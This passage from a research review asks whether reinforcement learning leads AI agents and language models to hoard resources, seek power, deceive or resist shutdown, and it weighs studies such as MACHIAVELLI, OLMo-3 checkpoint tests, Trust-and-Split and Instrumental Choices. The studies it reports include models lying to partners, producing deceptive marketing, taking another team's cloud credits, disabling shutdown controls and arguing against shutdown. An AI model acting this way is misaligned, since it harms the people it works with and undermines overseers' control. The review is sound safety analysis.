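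A complete experiment could train two groups of agents in the same mazes for the same number of steps. Chests would open only with a key for one group but without one for the other, whose mazes would still contain keys. Neither group would earn reward for collecting keys. The researchers would then test both groups in new mazes where chests open freely, and count the keys that each agent went out of its way to collect. Keys on the shortest route to a chest shouldn't count, because even an agent that ignored keys would pick them up.

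Suppose agents trained to need keys made detours for six keys in an average maze, while agents without that training made detours for two. The difference of four would be the effect carried over from training. A researcher who tested only the first group would have attributed all six to training.

The agents would need a fair chance to notice that the rules had changed. They should have a memory, and the count should start only after they have opened a chest without a key. Otherwise, an agent that kept collecting might just lack the information it needed to stop, like the agent in the jumping game that could not see the clock.

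As in the strategy-game test suggested earlier, researchers could add a small penalty for collecting surplus keys, then resume training and measure how long each group takes to stop collecting keys. If the agents that had once needed keys took much longer, their habit would have persisted even when it reduced their reward.

The experiment should also vary what the agents can collect. The test mazes could contain coins that do nothing and that neither group has seen before. Agents that had learned only to approach keys would have no reason to collect coins. If the agents that had needed keys collected more coins than the other group, they would have learned something broader about gathering objects. In another version, coins would open the chests and keys would be useless, which would test whether agents can transfer the idea of collecting what they need.

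The same design would work for denial. Researchers would train one group of hiders against seekers that can climb ramps and another against seekers that can't, then count the ramps each group locks away when no seeker can climb.

Larger generated worlds would offer more kinds of resource. In Craftax, a survival game built for research, players gather materials such as wood and stone to make tools. Researchers would have to remove the bonus that its standard reward gives for collecting some of these materials for the first time. They could study hoarding and denial together in Neural MMO, where many agents share a world with limited food and water.

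## Does the pattern recur in text games and in language models trained on outcomes?

The maze agents in the previous section could only have learned to collect keys by playing in mazes. A language model is first trained on vast amounts of human writing, in which people save money, fight over food and try to stay alive. If such a model hoards or resists shutdown, it may have learned that this earns reward, or it may be imitating that writing. The clearest way to find out is to change the reward and see whether the behaviour changes, but many recent experiments don't do this.

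### Power in text adventures

In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventure games in which an agent reads a scene and picks an action from a list. Labels record the points available and the harm each choice does, so researchers can compare the points an agent earns with the harm it causes. The power score adds up the character's physical energy, money, influence on other people's well-being and effect on social standing across a whole playthrough. Researchers rescale it so that an agent choosing at random gets 100.

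Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, repeated the comparison on ten of the games. They trained a separate agent on each game for 50,000 steps to earn points. Their language-model player was Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, which received a list of each game's achievements but no further training.

| Player | Share of available points | Power | Ethical violations |
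|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 2 7B, prompted | 12.8% | 101 | 104 |
| Trained on points | 29.7% | 164 | 162 |
| Trained on points, with a penalty for harmful choices | 27.7% | 106 | 106 |

The agents trained on points gained 64% more power than the random player, although their reward did not depend on the power labels. The last row suggests that they needed little of this extra power to score points. The agent in that row was trained the same way, except for a penalty whenever a classifier judged a choice to be immoral, harmful to others or power-seeking. The penalty removed about 90% of the extra power but only 11% of the extra points.

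Some of that surplus may have been a by-product. In Mujtaba and colleagues' results, power tended to rise and fall with killing, physical harm and stealing, so an agent that fights its way through a story may collect power whether or not the power helps it. The scores are also totals, so a character who survives longer has more chances to gain power and do harm. But the penalised agents earned almost as many points with far less power and harm, so longer games are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

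Agents seem to need training to find the less harmful routes. When the researchers left the original agents unchanged and gave a classifier equal weight in each choice, power fell to 96, but points also fell, to 15.6%.

Llama 2's low power score is weak evidence of restraint, because the model earned hardly more points than the random player. The ten games are also not typical, since the researchers picked those that covered the most kinds of wrongdoing.

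Penalising harm can also replace one kind of harm with another. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) reports that an agent with a similar penalty behaved better on ten measures but worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that the stories often offer a choice between a serious wrong, such as killing someone, and a milder one, such as deceiving them.

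### One model at sixteen points in its training

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think through its training, using checkpoints (saved copies) that its developers published from successive stages. The model first learned to copy example answers, then learned from pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. Finally, it went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a maths answer with the correct one or running tests on code.

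The researchers gave each checkpoint the same 76 written tasks from the InstrumentalEval benchmark. The tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend, and it has to describe its plans, including steps "that humans may not immediately notice".

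The model only wrote about what it would do. A second model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1 for instrumental behaviour, and the researchers counted the responses that scored 0.5 or more.

| Checkpoint | Tasks counted, out of 76 | Rate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After copying examples | 19 | 25.0% | 0.303 |
| After learning from pairs | 29 | 38.2% | 0.387 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 0.420 |
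| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 0.287 |
| Step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% | 0.255 |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 0.224 |

In Alparslan and colleagues' results, most of the rise from 25.0% to 46.1% happened before reinforcement learning began. They describe a rise early in reinforcement learning followed by a decline, but that early rise, from 38.2% to 46.1%, is a difference of only six tasks and may be chance. The rate was 34.2% at step 175, lower than at the start of reinforcement learning, and back at 38.2% by step 275.

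Another judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the responses from step 200, where the curve peaks. Two judges labelling at random would agree about half the time, so the peak is the least certain part of the curve.

The decline is more convincing, because the rate fell at every checkpoint tested after step 200. Between the end of example-copying and the final model, 13 tasks dropped out of the count and 3 entered it. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. In a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, the rate fell from 35.53% to 22.37%. For that model, 17 tasks dropped out and 7 entered, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The researchers tested the larger model only after example-copying and at the end of training, so its rate may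 have risen in between.

The size of the decline depends on the measure. From the first checkpoint to the last, the rate fell by 53% but the mean score by only 26%, partly because the rate does not reflect how far a response's score is from 0.5. The judges agreed on 88% of the final model's responses, but GPT-4o flagged only 12% of them, so a second judge that flagged nothing would have agreed with it just as often.

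The researchers also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens (several hundred words). Reinforcement learning often makes models reason for longer before they answer. If that happened here, some responses from later in training may have been cut off before the model described what it would do. Rerunning the tasks with a higher limit would show whether this happened.

Harmful language in some prompts does not seem to explain the curve. The researchers labelled each prompt for harmful language, a good cause and people who stood in the way, and these labels together accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores. The prompts were also identical at every checkpoint.

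If the decline is real, it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning makes a model more power-seeking regardless of what is rewarded. It is still consistent with the game cases. Alparslan and colleagues point out that rewarding correct maths or code gives a model little direct incentive to acquire resources, preserve itself or deceive anyone. In hide-and-seek, the hiders likewise left ramps alone until the seekers had learned to use them.

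Training on preferences may have a different effect. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 report by Ethan Perez and colleagues that models expressed a stronger wish to avoid shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. The rate also rose in OLMo-3 when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to report which kind of training a model received, not only whether it had reinforcement learning.

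### Experiments that changed what models were trained on

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports the closest language-model counterpart to the apple-gathering experiments. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning in three two-player games, including Trust-and-Split.

In each round of that game, two players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their demands.

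If both players always ask for everything, each gets five coins, and the average score is (50 + 5)/2 = 27.5. If they always give all the coins to the player who values them more, the average is (100 + 0)/2 = 50. But in any single round, the player who values the coins less can gain 5 points by demanding everything, and the other player then loses 50.

Models trained on their own scores scored 27.5. They honestly told each other which hand they held, but then asked for all the coins. Models rewarded for the sum of both scores averaged 49.9. The starting model and learning method were the same, so the difference in reward explains the difference in behaviour.

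Imitation of human text does not explain this greed well. In the prisoner's dilemma, another of the three games, all the models at first scored higher than constant selfishness would, but they lost that advantage during training. The researchers had also removed the game's name and relabelled its moves A and B to keep the models from simply recalling the standard advice.

Training also taught models to exploit a cooperative partner. One model trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that was not being trained, sometimes lied about which hand won, claiming that scissors beat rock. The larger model accepted this.

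Models pursuing their own scores mostly learned to cooperate with cooperators and punish selfish play when the learning method accounted for effects on their partner's interests, but two of eight training runs still ended in greed. Piche and colleagues could not reproduce the improvement with an OLMo-3 model, whose outputs became malformed in all three attempts.

Training for success can also encourage behaviour that nobody rewarded directly. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. Deception is different from hoarding, but like locking the ramps, it was rewarded only through its effect on the result.

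By contrast, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, directly selected for acquiring a resource. They put a small model in a network of simulated computers, told it to find and free up storage space for future backups, and trained later versions mainly on the runs that had gained space. In one series, the average amount of space a version took over rose from about 5 gigabytes to 26, with most of the increase after the first round of training. The designers had asked for this resource, as with gold in OpenAI Five, because the prompt named it as the goal and the selection favoured getting more of it. Dodgson and colleagues nevertheless describe the system as having no reward or objective.

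*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports that groups of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cooperated less, and earned less, than groups of GPT-4o when players could contribute to a shared fund. Developers generally train reasoning models with a lot of reinforcement learning, but o1 and GPT-4o also differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of training.

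### Experiments that only prompted a finished model

Most survival games for language models involve no training. Researchers describe a world to an already trained model, ask what it does, and repeat. Many prompts state the goal that the model's behavior then seems to reveal. For example, *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) tells the model that its primary goal is to survive by "maintaining your personal power" for 13 rounds, so a model that gathers power in that game is following its instructions.

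Such experiments are more useful when researchers change one part of the prompt or the world. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) describes an economy in which five small models spend energy on every word they produce and earn it back by answering questions. A model that runs out of energy is switched off until another donates some. The prompts made survival the main motivation, but told the models to maximise either their own energy or the group's. Changing this one instruction from the selfish goal to the group goal was enough to make models donate energy to revive others, and the donors were sometimes switched off as a result. Even with the selfish goal, models rarely used an option to sabotage others, though some gave self-serving advice.

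*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) varied the environment instead. Four copies of a model drew on a shared energy reserve that replenished itself, and each was instructed to keep its own electricity supply going. When the reserve could replenish as fast as the group needed, GPT, Gemini and Grok models all preserved it. When the group needed 20% more than the reserve could replenish, all three drained it below the level at which it replenished fastest within five to seven rounds, which left them with less energy later.

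This resembles the commons game in which agents ate the apples too fast, but here the models could not exclude one another or communicate. The researchers calculated that even self-interested players would have preserved the reserve if they valued each round's supply at 95% of the previous round's. The models acted as if they valued the future less than that. They overused the reserve rather than hoarding from it, since they took energy to meet current demand.

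Incentives also mattered in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), which placed six model families in organisations with bosses, wages and elections. Most models, including reliably honest ones, moved towards deal-making when paid a salary or towards deception when anonymous.

More realistic tasks produce less of this behaviour. *Instrumental Choices*, the benchmark of terminal tasks described at the start, found forbidden or otherwise instrumental shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. These included taking another team's cloud credits and disabling shutdown controls. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the cases. Blocking the honest way to finish raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect. The models mostly acquired or preserved things when they could not otherwise finish the task, which looks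 more like a response to an obstacle than a general tendency to seek resources.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence rather than a probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use.

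### Imitated or learned from reward?

A language model can learn to argue for its own survival without any reward for surviving. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on written answers that object to shutdown because it would destroy accumulated context and unfinished work. The trained behaviour carried over when the researchers tested the models in 36 new scenarios, in conversations of up to eight turns. Ordinary human writing used as training data also contains many similar arguments, though usually about people.

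Wording can matter as much as payoffs. In Masumori and Ikegami's energy game, the prompt told agents that they could "die" and "kill" and asked them to describe their "thoughts and feelings". Describing the situation as a game made GPT-4o much less aggressive, even though it could gain the same amount of energy. The agents in Gathering saw only coloured squares, so they could not have reacted to wording.

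Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to survival-oriented reasoning in human text. That is plausible, but they did not compare models trained on different text, and their results vary too much for a single survival instinct to explain them. In another test, where models were told to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal poison zone, GPT-4o obeyed in a third of trials, whereas GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always did. All of these models were trained on a great deal of human writing, so later training or differences in how they interpreted the task must also matter.

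Pretraining on text also removes a useful kind of evidence, the order in which behaviors appear. In hide-and-seek, that order helped show why hiders locked ramps. A language model might lock a ramp in its first game because its training text described ramps or that experiment. AlphaStar raised the same problem on a smaller scale, since it had copied human players before it learned from winning.

Imitation and reward can also work together. Alparslan and colleagues cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mostly makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce. A model that can already describe hoarding might therefore need only a few successes to start hoarding where it increases its reward, whereas the hide-and-seek agents needed millions of games to find their strategies. It might also hoard in a new setting where doing so doesn't increase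 its reward, because the situation resembles a familiar story.

Researchers could separate the effects of reward and imitation by training copies of one model in a survival game where gathering energy earns points for some copies and loses points for others. They would describe the game to half of each group in terms of hunger and death, and to the rest in terms of coloured tokens. If the models gathered energy only when it earned points, regardless of the description, reward would explain their behaviour. If the models given the hunger description kept gathering energy even when it lost them points, imitation would be the better explanation.

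### Do the newer results change the reading of the older cases?

Piche and colleagues' results strengthen the view that agents in the older games exploited one another because of the reward, not because their networks were small or their worlds simple. Large models that began with cooperative habits became greedy when trained on their own scores, and the same models learned to cooperate when the reward was shared. MACHIAVELLI shows that agents can also gain far more power than they need because nothing in their reward discourages it.

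The OLMo-3 results weaken the broader claim that reinforcement learning tends to produce power-seeking regardless of the task. The prompted survival games provide little evidence either way because their models were not learning from the games' payoffs.

None of these experiments gives a language model a resource that is useful but unrewarded, as the keys were in the keys-and-chests maze. Training directly favoured the coins in Trust-and-Split and the storage space in Dodgson and colleagues' study. A closer test would include a useful but unrewarded resource, train the model only on the final result, and count how much of the resource the model still gathers once it is no longer useful.
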